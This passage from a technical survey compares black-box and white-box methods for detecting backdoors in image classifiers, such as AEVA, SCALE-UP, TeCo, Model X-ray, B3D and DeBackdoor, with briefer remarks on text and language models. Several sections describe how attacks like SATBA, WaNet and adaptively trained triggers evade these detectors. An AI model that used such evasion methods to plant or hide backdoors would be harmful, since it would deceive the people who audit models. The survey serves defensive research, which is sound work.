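There is also direct evidence that whole-image backdoors respond to a different kind of perturbation from the one AEVA looks for. Wang and colleagues computed white-box perturbations for ten clean models, ten with BadNets triggers and ten with blended ones. They first limited each change to 8/255 per pixel value and varied the size of the square they could change. The blended models became easy to detect once the square was larger than 16×16. They then shrank the square to 2×2 and gradually raised the limit to 64/255. The BadNets models responded more as the limit rose, but the blended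 models hardly responded. AEVA's score rewards a single sharp peak, so it suits BadNets backdoors but misses the response of blended ones to small changes over a wide area.

### Reruns by other teams

Zhou and colleagues ran AEVA's published code against their own attack, SATBA. SATBA uses a clean copy of the network to find the regions of a picture that matter most for classification. It builds a trigger from the picture's features in those regions, so each picture gets a different trigger, and a second network hides the trigger in the picture. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, some of the older attacks pushed the anomaly index of certain labels above 4, but with SATBA the index stayed well below 4.

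AEVA more likely misses SATBA because SATBA spreads its changes thinly across each picture than because its trigger changes from picture to picture. A changing trigger doesn't necessarily defeat AEVA by itself, since AEVA never checks whether the peaks of different pictures coincide.

*Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition* (2023) presents a backdoor for vision models that other people will later fine-tune for their own tasks. Its test of AEVA compares the anomaly index of one label, "banana", in three classifiers:

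| Model | Anomaly index of "banana" |
|---|---|
| Clean | −0.651 |
| BadNets | 4.568 |
| Pre-trained Trojan | −0.653 |

AEVA narrowly detected the BadNets model. It missed the new attack, whose index was almost the same as the clean model's, so a lower threshold would not have separated the two.

Both reruns support Guo and colleagues' finding that AEVA can detect older attacks, and each adds an attack that AEVA misses. But the researchers who ran them wanted to show that their own attack evades detection, and they report only one score per attack, which is not enough to calculate a detection rate.

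## Label-only detectors that estimate no gradient

Several other methods also need only labels but, unlike AEVA, estimate no gradient. They alter images in large, planned ways and record when the label changes. Some of them catch triggers that AEVA misses because the trigger covers the whole image or changes from one image to the next. SCALE-UP, TeCo and the five-metric detector filter incoming images one at a time, while Model X-ray tests a whole model before anyone uses it.

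### Brightening the picture

In *SCALE-UP*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), with the same first author as AEVA, describe a filter that needs six queries per picture. It asks the model for the label of the original picture x, then multiplies all pixel values by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, cuts off anything above 1, and asks again each time. The score is the share of brightened copies that keep the original label:

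SPC(x) = (1/5) · Σₙ 1[C(n·x) = C(x)]

Here C(x) is the label of x, and 1[…] is 1 if the two labels agree and 0 otherwise. The filter flags the picture if the score exceeds a threshold.

This could work for a black-and-white patch because black stays at 0 and white is already at the maximum, so brightening doesn't change the patch. Multiplying by 11 turns every value above 0.09 white, and most of the horse around the patch disappears. This can't explain why the filter also detects WaNet, whose warp adds no pixels of its own. The paper gives a theorem for kernel regression, in which the model still predicts the target label after brightening as the number of poisoned pictures approaches the number of clean ones. Real attacks often poison about a tenth of the data, so the theorem is as far from practice as AEVA's lemmas.

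The experiments are more convincing. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which here measures how well the filter separates triggered pictures from clean ones rather than backdoored models from clean ones, averaged 0.928 over six attacks on CIFAR-10 and 0.905 on Tiny ImageNet. For WaNet it was 0.918 and 0.943. AUROC stayed above 0.93 on Tiny ImageNet at every patch size tested, including large ones. The filter did worst, at 0.816 and 0.763, on a clean-label attack that spreads its pattern over the whole picture. In some classes, even clean pictures tend to keep their label when brightened, but correcting for this with 100 clean pictures per class raised the averages by only about 0.005.

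Huang and colleagues found much more variation when they ran SCALE-UP on a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet. It detected WaNet perfectly but scored only 0.742 for BadNets and 0.515, which is close to guessing, for two of the seven attacks.

An attacker who expects this filter can add brightened triggered pictures to the training data with their correct labels, so that the model learns to ignore the trigger in brighter pictures. In Guo and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, this reduced the AUROC to 0.467, but the backdoor also stopped working when they added a little random noise. An operator could therefore add noise to incoming pictures, though the attacker could presumably train on noisy triggered pictures too.

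### Corrupting it in fifteen ways

*Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, CVPR 2023) describes TeCo, a method that needs no clean pictures. TeCo applies 15 common kinds of image corruption, such as noise and blur, to the incoming picture. For each kind, it raises the severity from 1 to 5 until the label changes and records that severity, or 6 if the label never changes. The score is the standard deviation of the 15 numbers.

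Suppose the label of a clean frog picture changes at severity 3 under twelve corruptions and at severity 4 under the other three. The standard deviation of these severities is 0.4. A frog picture with the trigger might lose the target label at severity 1 under five corruptions that destroy the trigger and keep it under the other ten, which gives a standard deviation of 2.4. The filter flags pictures with high standard deviations. It uses at most 76 queries per picture, including one for the original.

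The AUROC averaged 0.943 across five data sets, four networks and seven attacks. Invisible triggers and triggers that differ from picture to picture were no harder to detect than others. The lowest AUROC, 0.682, was for an ordinary BadNets patch on a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10.

AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but an operator has to pick one and has little to base it on without triggered examples. With the threshold fixed at 1 for every model, TeCo correctly sorted about 79% of pictures as clean or triggered, but only 65% on Tiny ImageNet with a convolutional network. An operator with some clean pictures could at least set the threshold to limit false alarms.

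Liu and colleagues also built attacks against their own filter, TeCo, by adding a training term that makes the classifier respond to corruption similarly on clean and triggered pictures. Their conclusion that such attacks sacrifice performance holds for BadNets, whose attack success rate fell from 95% to 74% or lower, but SSBA, which hides a different invisible pattern in each picture, lost little. The version of SSBA that best evaded TeCo on CIFAR-10 lowered the filter's AUROC from 0.868 to 0.591, while the trigger still worked on 92% of pictures and clean accuracy fell by only three points, to 90%. The same attack failed to evade TeCo on CIFAR-100 and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs.

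### Pasting pieces between pictures

A trigger should override other features in any picture that contains it. Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2023), in *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection*, test this with 30 clean pictures. They paste the centre of the incoming picture into the same place in each clean picture, then count how often the clean picture takes on the incoming picture's label and how often it keeps its own. They then paste the centres of the clean pictures into the incoming picture and count the same two outcomes. A trigger in a corner survives this second paste, so the incoming picture tends to keep its label. These four counts serve as metrics, and a fifth measures how often the label holds when they add random noise.

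The pieces come in 16 sizes and the noise in 16 strengths, so each metric is a list of 16 numbers. For each metric, an outlier detector fitted to the 30 clean pictures measures how unusual the list is, and another detector combines the five results. The method needs only labels, but it takes about 1,440 queries per picture (three operations × 16 settings × 30 pictures). Fitting the detectors takes another 43,000 queries, once per model.

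The detector's AUROC was between 0.924 and 0.992 in 15 test cases, including an image filter and a digit model whose trigger raises every label by one. In the hardest case, WaNet on CIFAR-10, it caught 87% of triggered pictures and wrongly rejected 11% of clean ones. Removing the noise metric lowered the AUROC in that case from 0.924 to 0.508, so pasting contributed almost nothing. Fu and colleagues suggest that an attacker could evade the detector with a trigger that isn't confined to a region and resists noise about as well as ordinary features do.

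### Filters on clean models

A filter helps only once an attacker sends a trigger, and it rejects some clean pictures even if the model has no backdoor. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend testing the model first and using a filter only if the model is infected and the owner still needs the model.

They support this with AUROCs for TeCo and SCALE-UP, which were 0.81 and 0.79 on a BadNets model but 0.45 and 0.51 on a clean one. The low AUROCs on the clean model are harmless because the trigger does nothing there, so the filter doesn't need to tell stamped pictures from others. The problem on a clean model is false alarms, which AUROC doesn't measure. Fu and colleagues measured their effect for their own detector on a clean digit model, where accuracy fell from 98.95% to 95.86% when rejected pictures were counted as errors.

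Even on an infected model, most alarms will usually be false. If one picture in 10,000 carries a trigger, and a filter catches 90% of triggered pictures and rejects 5% of clean ones, only about one rejected picture in 560 carries a trigger. An operator could tolerate this many false alarms where a person can check the rejected pictures, but they would be hard to accept in a car that has to read a sign immediately.

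### Mapping the space between three pictures

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Model X-ray*, test the whole model and need neither a trigger nor a gradient. They choose three clean pictures, say a frog, a ship and a dog, and consider every picture of the form

x₁ + s·(x₂ − x₁) + t·(x₃ − x₁)

These pictures form a flat plane through the three originals. The tester lays a grid of 100 × 100 points over part of the plane, queries the model for the label at each point, and colours a map by label. In a clean model, "frog", "ship" and "dog" usually fill a good part of the map. In a backdoored model, their regions shrink and the target label tends to surround them. Su and colleagues suspect that the shortcut to the target label causes this, because it lets moderate changes in many directions produce that label.

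They average two scores over 20 maps. One is the share of the map that has the labels of the three pictures. The other is the Rényi entropy of the label shares p₁, p₂ and so on:

RE = (1/(1 − α)) · log Σ pₘ^α, with α = 10

Low values of either score suggest a backdoor. With α = 10, the largest share dominates the sum, and the entropy is close to (10/9)·log(1/p), where p is that share. A model therefore falls below Su and colleagues' CIFAR-10 threshold of 0.873 roughly when one label fills more than 46% of the map (assuming natural logarithms). If only one label is infected, the tester can also identify it from the map. In some of their models, the infected label filled 80% to 90% of the map.

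The team trained 20 clean models and 140 infected ones for each of four combinations of data set and network. The area score separated them with an average AUROC of 0.892 on CIFAR-10 and between 0.944 and 0.980 on the other three. It did worst on the colour-coarsening attack BPP, with an AUROC of 0.747 on CIFAR-10. Su and colleagues didn't compare their method with AEVA. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, the area score reached 1.000 and AEVA's own result was 0.930, but the two were tested on different models.

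Making twenty maps takes 200,000 queries and 60 clean pictures, regardless of how many labels the model has. One AEVA round on CIFAR-10 takes more than three times as many queries. At the 2019 rate limit of Google's image service, 200,000 queries would take just under two hours.

The method's entropy score can miss blended triggers. WaNet makes the regions of the three pictures larger than in a clean model, so the published rule, which flags only small regions, would miss it. Backdoors with many target labels are also harder to detect. With ten targets on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.746 for the area score and 0.423 for the entropy score.

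The threshold is a bigger problem for a buyer. AEVA compares one model's labels with each other, whereas Model X-ray compares the model with others. Su and colleagues derived Model X-ray's entropy thresholds (0.873 for CIFAR-10, 1.194 for CIFAR-100 and 2.040 for GTSRB) from a small set of models already known to be clean or backdoored. A buyer with a single model would have to obtain or train similar ones to set a threshold.

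The maps also extend far beyond the three pictures, because Su and colleagues widen them by a factor of five in each direction. If this means adding five times the triangle's width on every side, the triangle covers only about 0.4% of the map. Most of the other points are not valid pictures. At s = 5 and t = 0, for example, a pixel that is 0.2 in one picture and 0.8 in the other gets the value 3.2, above the maximum of 1. A program that accepts raw numbers may process this value, but a service that takes image files can't receive it. Clipping values at 1 would change the map, and the thresholds might no longer apply.

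### Model tests that need more than labels

Huang and colleagues' detector, BProm, needs the model's confidence in every class, although they call it black-box. It surrounds pictures from an unrelated data set with a border of adjustable pixels, called a visual prompt, and tunes the border until the suspect model classifies those pictures as accurately as it can. They found that backdoored models adapt badly to this new task. To use this, they train about 20 clean and backdoored models, tune a border for each, and train a classifier on the models' confidence values to predict whether the suspect model has a backdoor. With a reserve of clean pictures equal to 10% of the test set, the AUROC averaged 1.000 on CIFAR-10 and 0.983 on GTSRB. BProm performs poorly when every class has its own target label. For blended triggers on CIFAR-10, its AUROC fell to 0.607 when the attacker poisoned only 5%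 of the training data.

Whether BProm would work with labels alone is an open question. A tester could still measure a model's accuracy on the new task, but the search for a good border would have only the number of correct answers to guide it, and it could stall as trigger inversion does with labels alone. BProm's classifier would also need retraining on labels.

*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) describes a detector that needs no clean pictures but has to send inputs directly to the classifier head, the last part of the network, and read the logits, the raw scores behind the probabilities. Users of a sealed program or an online service can do neither.

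*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a consumer authority poses as a customer and orders a model from a training service, supplying the data and the training recipe. The authority also trains fewer than 30 models of its own, some clean and some backdoored, and checks whether the delivered model lies close to the clean ones. The test targets semantic backdoors, in which natural images unrelated to the task, rather than an added pattern, produce the chosen label. In the most reliable version, the authority asks the provider to make the model resistant to adversarial perturbations and then reconstructs inputs from the model itself, which requires access to more than labels. The test also covers only the provider's conduct on one order, so it is little help to a buyer who already has a finished model of unknown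 origin.

### What each method costs and tells the tester

The table compares the label-only methods on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Queries | Clean pictures | What the tester learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCALE-UP | 6 per picture | None, or 100 per class | Whether this picture is suspect |
| TeCo | Up to 76 per picture | None | Whether this picture is suspect |
| Five-metric detector | About 1,440 per picture | 30, plus 100 to tune the threshold | Whether this picture is suspect |
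| Model X-ray | 200,000 per model | 60, plus reference models | Whether the model is suspect, and often the target label |
| AEVA | 720,000 to 18 million per model | 400 | Whether the model is suspect, and the target label |

A filter keeps making queries for as long as the model is in use. The five-metric detector reaches AEVA's total of 18 million queries after 12,500 pictures, while SCALE-UP reaches it after three million.

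Model X-ray seems the better first test for a buyer who has reference models and can send raw numbers. It needs fewer queries than AEVA and has been tested on triggers that cover the whole picture. AEVA suits a buyer who has a single model with many classes, suspects a small patch, and can make the queries it requires. A clean result from both would be stronger evidence than a clean result from one, because they detect different traces of a backdoor, but nobody appears to have measured how often they miss the same models.

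### Text classifiers and language models

AEVA's way of estimating gradients doesn't work for text. A text model receives tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. AEVA's binary search for the boundary needs inputs halfway between two others, but no token lies halfway between "film" and "ship". The tester could replace the words of one sentence with those of another, one at a time, until the label flips. That locates the boundary only to within one word, and a single word can completely change a sentence's meaning.

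Random directions have no good counterpart in text either. In a picture, every random direction changes all the pixels slightly, including those under the trigger, so every query gives a little information about the trigger. Replacing a token at random reveals nothing about a trigger word unless the replacement is that word. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, 200 queries that each replace five tokens have about a 3% chance of including a particular token. The network converts each token into a list of numbers, which a white-box tester can change in small steps, but a service accepts only text.

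SCALE-UP has no direct equivalent for text, because a sentence can't be multiplied the way pixel values can. Pasting does have one, since a tester could copy part of a suspicious sentence into clean ones and check whether they take on its label. Fu and colleagues tested their detector only on images, and grammar might cause trouble, since a pasted phrase can change a sentence's label even without a backdoor.

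*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a detector for text backdoors that needs scores. It runs a small set of sentences through a model and uses the log-probabilities of the correct labels as a description of the model. For tasks that label every word, such as finding names, it records one value per labelled word. Labels would be a poor substitute on so few sentences. An accurate model labels nearly all clean sentences correctly with or without a backdoor, so clean and infected models would have almost the same description.

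A tester may learn more from a language model that writes its answers than from a classifier that always returns the same label for the same input. Many services pick each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so a tester can estimate an answer's probability by repeating the prompt and counting how often that answer appears. With a thousand repetitions, the tester can estimate a probability of 5% to within about 0.7 percentage points. Distinguishing probabilities close to 100%, such as 99.9% and 99.99%, takes several thousand repetitions.

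A model that generates text has no short list of labels to compare. If each of 30,000 tokens counted as a label, AEVA would have to push prompts from one label to another for about 900 million pairs. The planted behaviour may also be an insulting reply or a flaw in a piece of code, which the model can write in many ways, so the tester would first have to decide which outputs count as the same answer.

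## What is lost without confidence scores or gradients

A tester who sees the probability of every class can search for the trigger itself, and one who also has the weights can search faster and look inside the network. This extra access improves detection only modestly over AEVA when the trigger is a small patch. The gain is much larger for triggers that change the whole picture, but only if the detector searches for that kind of trigger.

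### Searching for the trigger with scores

B3D, the detector by Dong and colleagues, does trigger inversion without gradients. The loss, F(m, Δ), is low when a candidate trigger sends the clean pictures to the suspected label and covers little of each picture. The tester can compute F for any candidate by stamping it on the pictures and reading the probabilities, but can't directly see how F would change if the candidate changed slightly.

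B3D therefore keeps a probability distribution over triggers and shifts it towards the ones that score well. Each entry of the mask has its own probability of being 1 (a Bernoulli distribution), and the pattern comes from a Gaussian distribution around a centre:

m ~ Bernoulli(g(θₘ)), Δ = g(θ_Δ + σ·ε), with g(z) = ½(tanh z + 1)

The lists θₘ and θ_Δ are what B3D adjusts. The function g squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, ε is standard normal noise, and σ is 0.1. In each update, B3D draws k = 50 masks while keeping the pattern at its centre, then 50 patterns while keeping the mask at its average. The two gradient estimates are

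Gₘ = (1/k) · Σ F(mⱼ, g(θ_Δ)) · 2(mⱼ − g(θₘ))

G_Δ = (1/(kσ)) · Σ F(g(θₘ), g(θ_Δ + σ·εⱼ)) · εⱼ

Adam, a standard optimiser, then moves θₘ and θ_Δ in the direction that lowers the loss.

For a single mask entry with probability g of being 1, the estimate in the first formula has expected value 2g(1 − g)(A − B), where A is the average loss of candidates that cover the entry and B is the average loss of those that don't. Suppose g is 0.1 and covering the entry raises the probability of "bird" from 0.001 to 0.003 on every picture. The loss falls from 6.9 to 5.8, so the expected estimate is 0.18 × (−1.1), or about −0.2, and Adam makes the entry more likely to be part of the mask. The search makes this progress even though the model still labels every picture a horse or a frog.

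In this example, drawing only 50 masks gives a single update noise of about 0.6, three times the signal. Over 100 updates, the signal would grow to more than three times the noise. Subtracting the mean loss from each F, much as HopSkipJumpAttack subtracts the mean sign, would remove most of the noise, but the B3D formulas don't include this step.

Dong and colleagues compared B3D with two white-box detectors, Neural Cleanse and TABOR. TABOR adds further penalties to Neural Cleanse's loss. B3D-SS is a version of B3D that needs no clean pictures. The table shows the share of models each method judged correctly.

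| Method | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | ImageNet, ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 95.0% | 100% | 96.0% |
| TABOR | 95.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| B3D | 97.5% | 100% | 96.0% |
| B3D-SS | 97.5% | 100% | 95.5% |

B3D was more accurate than Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 because it raised fewer false alarms, flagging 2 of the 50 clean models while Neural Cleanse flagged 8. Of the 150 backdoored models, B3D missed 3 and Neural Cleanse missed 2. On a second network, VGG-16, Neural Cleanse was more accurate, at 98.5% to B3D's 97.0%. Scores (used by B3D) and gradients (used by Neural Cleanse) were therefore about equally good for finding these triggers, which were patches of 1×1 to 3×3 pixels on CIFAR-10.

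These percentages are higher than AEVA's partly because Dong and colleagues counted a backdoored model as detected even if B3D also flagged uninfected labels, which AEVA's inventors treat as an error. Under AEVA's stricter rule, B3D was right on 130 of the 150 backdoored CIFAR-10 models, or 86.7%, the same share as AEVA reached on its own BadNets models. Most of B3D's extra flags were on models with single-pixel triggers, and without those models its share was 94%. Some of the extra flags may be correct. Dong and colleagues examined one model with two flagged labels and concluded that it had two backdoors, although they had planted only one.

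B3D used 10,000 clean test images on CIFAR-10, while AEVA used 400. B3D-SS replaces B3D's clean images with 1,000 synthetic ones. It starts from random noise and uses the model's confidence scores to adjust the images until the model assigns 100 of them to each class. The balance matters because if the model already classified most of the images as "bird", the search would find a tiny trigger for "bird" in any model, backdoored or not. Starting from random noise didn't work for the larger ImageNet images, so B3D-SS used an image generator instead.

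### Replacing the loss with a count of labels

A tester who sees only labels could run the same updates but replace the logarithmic loss with the share of pictures that a candidate fails to flip. In the example, covering the useful entry flips no pictures, so the update no longer favours it.

The penalty on mask size remains and makes every entry less likely to be covered, so the updates would shrink the mask towards nothing. The tester could lower the penalty until some candidate succeeds, but the updates would then have no direction. Suppose a random candidate has a 1 in 100,000 chance of changing the label of a given picture. An update that tries 50 masks on 32 pictures makes 1,600 queries, so about 98% of such updates would produce no label change.

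The tester could also start from a candidate trigger that already works, such as a photograph of a bird that covers the whole picture, and shrink it. The share of flipped pictures then changes during the search, in steps of about three percentage points with 32 pictures. But this search finds which parts of the bird can be removed. Nothing in it favors adding the attacker's sixteen pixels, so it would probably stop at a large mask.

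Having only labels is much less of a handicap at the decision boundary than far from it. If a tester could measure the exact slope along each of B random directions at the boundary, in an input space of d dimensions, the same reasoning that gives the label-only formula would give an expected cosine of 1/√(1 + d/B) between the estimate and the gradient. For CIFAR-10 and 200 directions, this is 0.25, compared with 0.20 for labels. A tester with only labels needs about 1.6 (π/2) times as many random directions for the same accuracy. The main loss is that the tester cannot measure anything far from the boundary, where a search for a shared trigger has to begin.

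Services can also return incomplete or rounded scores. If a service returns only the winning label and its confidence, the tester can see the confidence for "horse" fall but can't tell whether the probability of "bird" is rising. A service that rounds probabilities to two decimals would hide a rise from 0.001 to 0.003, because it would report both as 0.00.

### DeBackdoor

DeBackdoor, the detector by Popovic and colleagues, also searches for a trigger with scores, but tries one candidate at a time. Its search objective is a smoothed version of the attack success rate. For each triggered picture, the tester computes the margin S, the target label's lead over its strongest rival. The smoothed rate over b pictures is

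cASR = (1/b) · Σ 1 / (1 + exp(−κ·S))

The constant κ sets how sharply each term changes from 0 to 1. With a very large κ, each term is 1 if the picture gets the target label and 0 otherwise, so the formula gives the ordinary success rate. With a smaller κ, a trigger that brings a picture closer to the target label raises the score even if the label stays the same.

The method needs the probability of the suspected label and the highest probability among the other labels, so it doesn't work with labels alone. The paper leaves some doubt about which scores the experiments used. If they were probabilities, the margin between them couldn't exceed 1, and with the paper's best κ of 0.6 the smoothed rate could never rise above 0.65. But the detection threshold is 0.95, and some reported rates reach 0.999. The experiments may have used logits, whose margins have no such limit. Using logits wouldn't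 require more access than using probabilities, because the difference between two logits equals the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities.

The search is a form of simulated annealing. It starts with a random trigger and makes a small change at each step, such as a new pixel value, shape or position. It keeps the change if the smoothed rate rises. It also keeps some changes that lower the rate, often at first but rarely towards the end, so that it can leave a poor region of the search space. Popovic and colleagues run 10,000 steps for each label and flag the model if any trigger reaches 95%.

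DeBackdoor justifies its method partly with proofs that simulated annealing finds the best solution given enough steps. These proofs are weak evidence that 10,000 steps are enough in a search space that includes far more than the 55 million black-and-white 4×4 patches. The experiments are better evidence for the method. On the Trojan Detection Challenge, DeBackdoor separated clean and backdoored models perfectly for all blended triggers and for patches on three of the four data sets. Its AUROC fell to 0.9 for patches on handwritten digits, where some patches were large enough to redraw the digit.

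One of their experiments shows the value of scores directly. When they raised κ, which brought the objective closer to a count of labels, AUROC fell significantly. They used fewer search steps than usual in this test because the full search was too accurate to show a difference. The result supports the expectation that a label-only search would struggle, but it doesn't show how well one would do if it ran for longer.

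### AEVA and B3D on newer attacks

Popovic and colleagues also ran AEVA and B3D, in one of the few tests of AEVA by another team on a large set of models. They included two attacks called WaNet, which warps the picture, and LIRA, which trains a network to produce a different faint noise pattern for each picture. Each attack had a version that sends all triggered pictures to one label and an all-to-all version in which each class has its own target label.

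| Attack | AEVA and B3D | DeBackdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Patches and blended patterns (Trojan Detection Challenge) | Less accurate than DeBackdoor | AUROC 1.0, or 0.9 for patches on digits |
| WaNet | AEVA near random; B3D above random only on digits | AUROC 1.00 for both versions |
| LIRA | Better than on WaNet, but below DeBackdoor | AUROC 1.00 for both versions |
| Small patches whose position decides which of several models they fool | Effective | Effective |
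| Generated patches at random positions | Better as the number of triggers grows | Effective at every number tested |

AEVA could hardly tell models infected with warps from clean ones, and its own evaluation had not included warps. Both detectors did better on LIRA because training a model to respond to a different pattern in each picture also leaves it with some fixed triggers that work on any picture, which Popovic and colleagues call by-products of the attack.

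The DeBackdoor paper describes AEVA and B3D as constructing a trigger for each class, and attributes their failures to hill climbing that gets stuck and objectives that are too discrete. But AEVA constructs no shared trigger, and B3D's loss is as continuous as DeBackdoor's. A simpler explanation for the failures on WaNet is that AEVA looks for a peak and B3D looks for a small mask, and a warp produces neither. DeBackdoor succeeds because the tester specifies that it should search over warps.

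DeBackdoor evaluates each trigger by its success rate, so it doesn't need the outlier test, which fails on all-to-all attacks and on classifiers with two labels. But to detect an all-to-all attack, the tester has to run a separate search for each pair of source and target labels. On CIFAR-10, that means searching 90 pairs instead of ten targets.

Judging a model by a fixed success rate can miss backdoors. LIRA models reached an average smoothed rate of 75.0% on CIFAR-10 with one target label, and 59.3% on GTSRB in the all-to-all version. Clean models averaged 15.8% and 10.2%, so a tester with many models of each kind can easily separate the two groups. But a buyer who has only one model and uses the standard 95% threshold would often pass an infected one. Popovic and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold when the search only approximates the attack, but a buyer who doesn't know which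 attack to expect can't tell when to lower it.

The paper gives running times for DeBackdoor only. Testing one label for patches took 66 seconds for the CIFAR-10 network, 60 seconds for a vision transformer on GTSRB, and 16 seconds for a small digit network. On CIFAR-10, searches took 18 seconds for warps and 9 seconds for faint noise. Testing all ten CIFAR-10 labels for patches, blended patterns, warps and faint noise would take about 24 minutes.

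### How the white-box detectors work

Neural Cleanse solves the same inversion problem as B3D, with exact gradients:

1. Let each mask entry take any value from 0 to 1, so that the loss changes smoothly with the mask.
2. Stamp the current candidate on a batch of clean pictures and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every entry of the mask and the pattern.
3. Take a step with Adam, and adjust the weight of the size penalty so that more than 99% of the pictures still receive the suspected label.
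4. Repeat until the mask stops shrinking, do the same for every other label, and use the median absolute deviation to flag unusually small masks.

White-box access saves the most work in step 2. One backward pass through the network gives the exact derivative for each of the thousands of entries, whereas B3D has to draw 100 candidates to get two noisy estimates.

The decimal mask in step 1 can cause false alarms. In one clean CIFAR-10 model that Dong and colleagues examined, Neural Cleanse found masks with sizes between 30.1 and 44.8 for nine labels and 20.5 for the tenth. The median is 35.6 and the scaled MAD is 3.5, so the smallest mask is 4.3 scaled MADs below the median and looks like a clear outlier. That mask was spread faintly over a large part of the picture, unlike a patch. B3D avoids most such solutions because it samples masks made only of zeros and ones.

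DL-TND, the detector from *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks*, compares a single perturbation shared by many images with perturbations computed separately for each image. It treats high similarity between them as a sign of a backdoor. If a label has no backdoor, many unrelated perturbations can push different images across the decision boundary, so the similarity should be low.

AEVA can compute only the separate perturbations, so it has no shared perturbation to compare them with and must rely on their shape. A tester with confidence scores could in principle compute both kinds, using an estimate like B3D's for the shared one.

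### AEVA against Neural Cleanse and DL-TND

Guo and colleagues ran both white-box detectors on their own models, using the released code. Each comparison in the table covers 60 infected and 60 clean models, and the numbers are AUROCs.

| Data set | Attack | AEVA | Neural Cleanse | DL-TND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 0.930 | 0.976 | 0.999 |
| | Watermark | 0.968 | 0.983 | 1.000 |
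| | Label-consistent | 0.968 | 0.961 | 0.992 |
| | Invisible | 0.970 | 0.980 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 | BadNets | 0.973 | 0.978 | 0.999 |
| | Watermark | 0.992 | 0.961 | 1.000 |
| | Label-consistent | 0.981 | 0.964 | 0.999 |
| | Invisible | 0.984 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| Tiny ImageNet | BadNets | 0.988 | 0.956 | 0.999 |
| | Watermark | 0.999 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| | Label-consistent | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.999 |
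| | Invisible | 0.986 | 0.982 | 0.999 |

DL-TND was the most accurate in every row. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, it judged 99.2% of the models correctly, compared with 95.0% for Neural Cleanse and 91.5% for AEVA. Per 120 models, DL-TND made about 1 error, Neural Cleanse 6 and AEVA 10 or 11. On Tiny ImageNet, DL-TND judged 99.1% correctly, AEVA 97.9% and Neural Cleanse 91.6%, so AEVA made only two or three errors per 120 models and Neural Cleanse about ten.

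AEVA and Neural Cleanse are harder to rank. With 60 models of each kind, an AUROC of 0.930 has a standard error of about 0.025, so AEVA's deficit on CIFAR-10 and its lead on Tiny ImageNet could each be due to chance. The pattern across attacks is slightly more informative, with Neural Cleanse ahead in three of the four CIFAR-10 rows, and AEVA ahead in three of the four Tiny ImageNet rows and tied in the fourth.

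One likely reason is that AEVA's score gets steadier with more classes. It adds up peaks from 9 source classes on CIFAR-10 and 199 on Tiny ImageNet, so chance peaks matter less on Tiny ImageNet. Tiny ImageNet images also have four times as many values, so a perturbation spread over the whole image is flatter and a 4×4 trigger produces a sharper contrast. Neural Cleanse has one mask per label however many classes there are, and with 200 labels it is more likely that at least one uninfected label has a small mask by chance. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by varying only the number of classes.

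The comparison comes from the paper that introduced AEVA. AEVA's threshold was chosen on a separate set of models, and the paper doesn't describe similar tuning for the other two detectors. This could affect the accuracy figures but not AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. The Neural Cleanse result on CIFAR-10 does look fair, since its 95.0% accuracy on BadNets models matches what Dong and colleagues obtained on their own BadNets models.

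The comparison covers small triggers with one target label, which suit all three methods. It doesn't show how far AEVA would fall behind on larger patches, which flatten the peak it looks for. Neural Cleanse should also work less well as the trigger approaches the size of an ordinary label's mask, but that may happen only at a much larger trigger size. Guo and colleagues point out that models with many infected labels also defeat Neural Cleanse, DL-TND and several other white-box detectors.

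### Queries

When scores are available, the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of labels, because one trigger search covers pictures from all the other classes. For AEVA, which uses only labels, it grows with the square of the number of labels. DeBackdoor, which uses scores, tests 10,000 candidate triggers on 32 pictures each. That takes at least 320,000 queries per label, or 3.2 million for CIFAR-10 and 64 million for the 200 labels of Tiny ImageNet. AEVA needs between 720,000 and 18 million queries for CIFAR-10, so scores don't necessarily reduce the number there. For Tiny ImageNet, a single round of AEVA estimates takes about 318 million queries, roughly five times DeBackdoor's minimum.

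B3D probably needs more queries than DeBackdoor. Each update tries 100 candidates on a batch of pictures. Assuming batches of 32 pictures and 1,000 updates, it would make 3.2 million queries per label, ten times as many as DeBackdoor. In the B3D experiments, results were similar with anywhere from 20 to 100 candidates per update, so a tester might cut the total by more than half.

A white-box tester doesn't have to pay a service for queries or get past its rate limits. The tester still has to run the network many times, but this takes little time on a local computer, and each pass returns a full gradient. The difference matters most for an online service with many classes. If the buyer has the model as a program that returns scores but hides the weights, DeBackdoor's running times show that this is only a minor inconvenience.

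### Recovering the trigger

AEVA produces a suspected label and a set of perturbations, while a trigger search produces a patch that the tester can stamp on new pictures. A patch makes it easier to check for a false alarm, since the tester can measure its success rate and how much of the picture it covers. It also makes the result easier to show to a vendor or a court.

The recovered patch usually differs from the planted one. Popovic and colleagues compared the textures of recovered and planted patches using cosine similarity. On CIFAR-10, the average similarity was 0.021, compared with 0.007 for a random texture. It was also close to zero on CIFAR-100 and GTSRB. It was high only on handwritten digits, at 0.842. The recovered patches still usually had higher success rates than the planted ones.

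The recovered trigger's position isn't reliable either. Dong and colleagues took five CIFAR-10 models with single-pixel triggers and moved each trigger to every position in the image. The triggers worked at many positions besides the ones used in training. They also trained a model with two triggers for the same label, and B3D recovered only one of them. A tester who blocks the recovered patch may therefore leave the attacker's trigger working.

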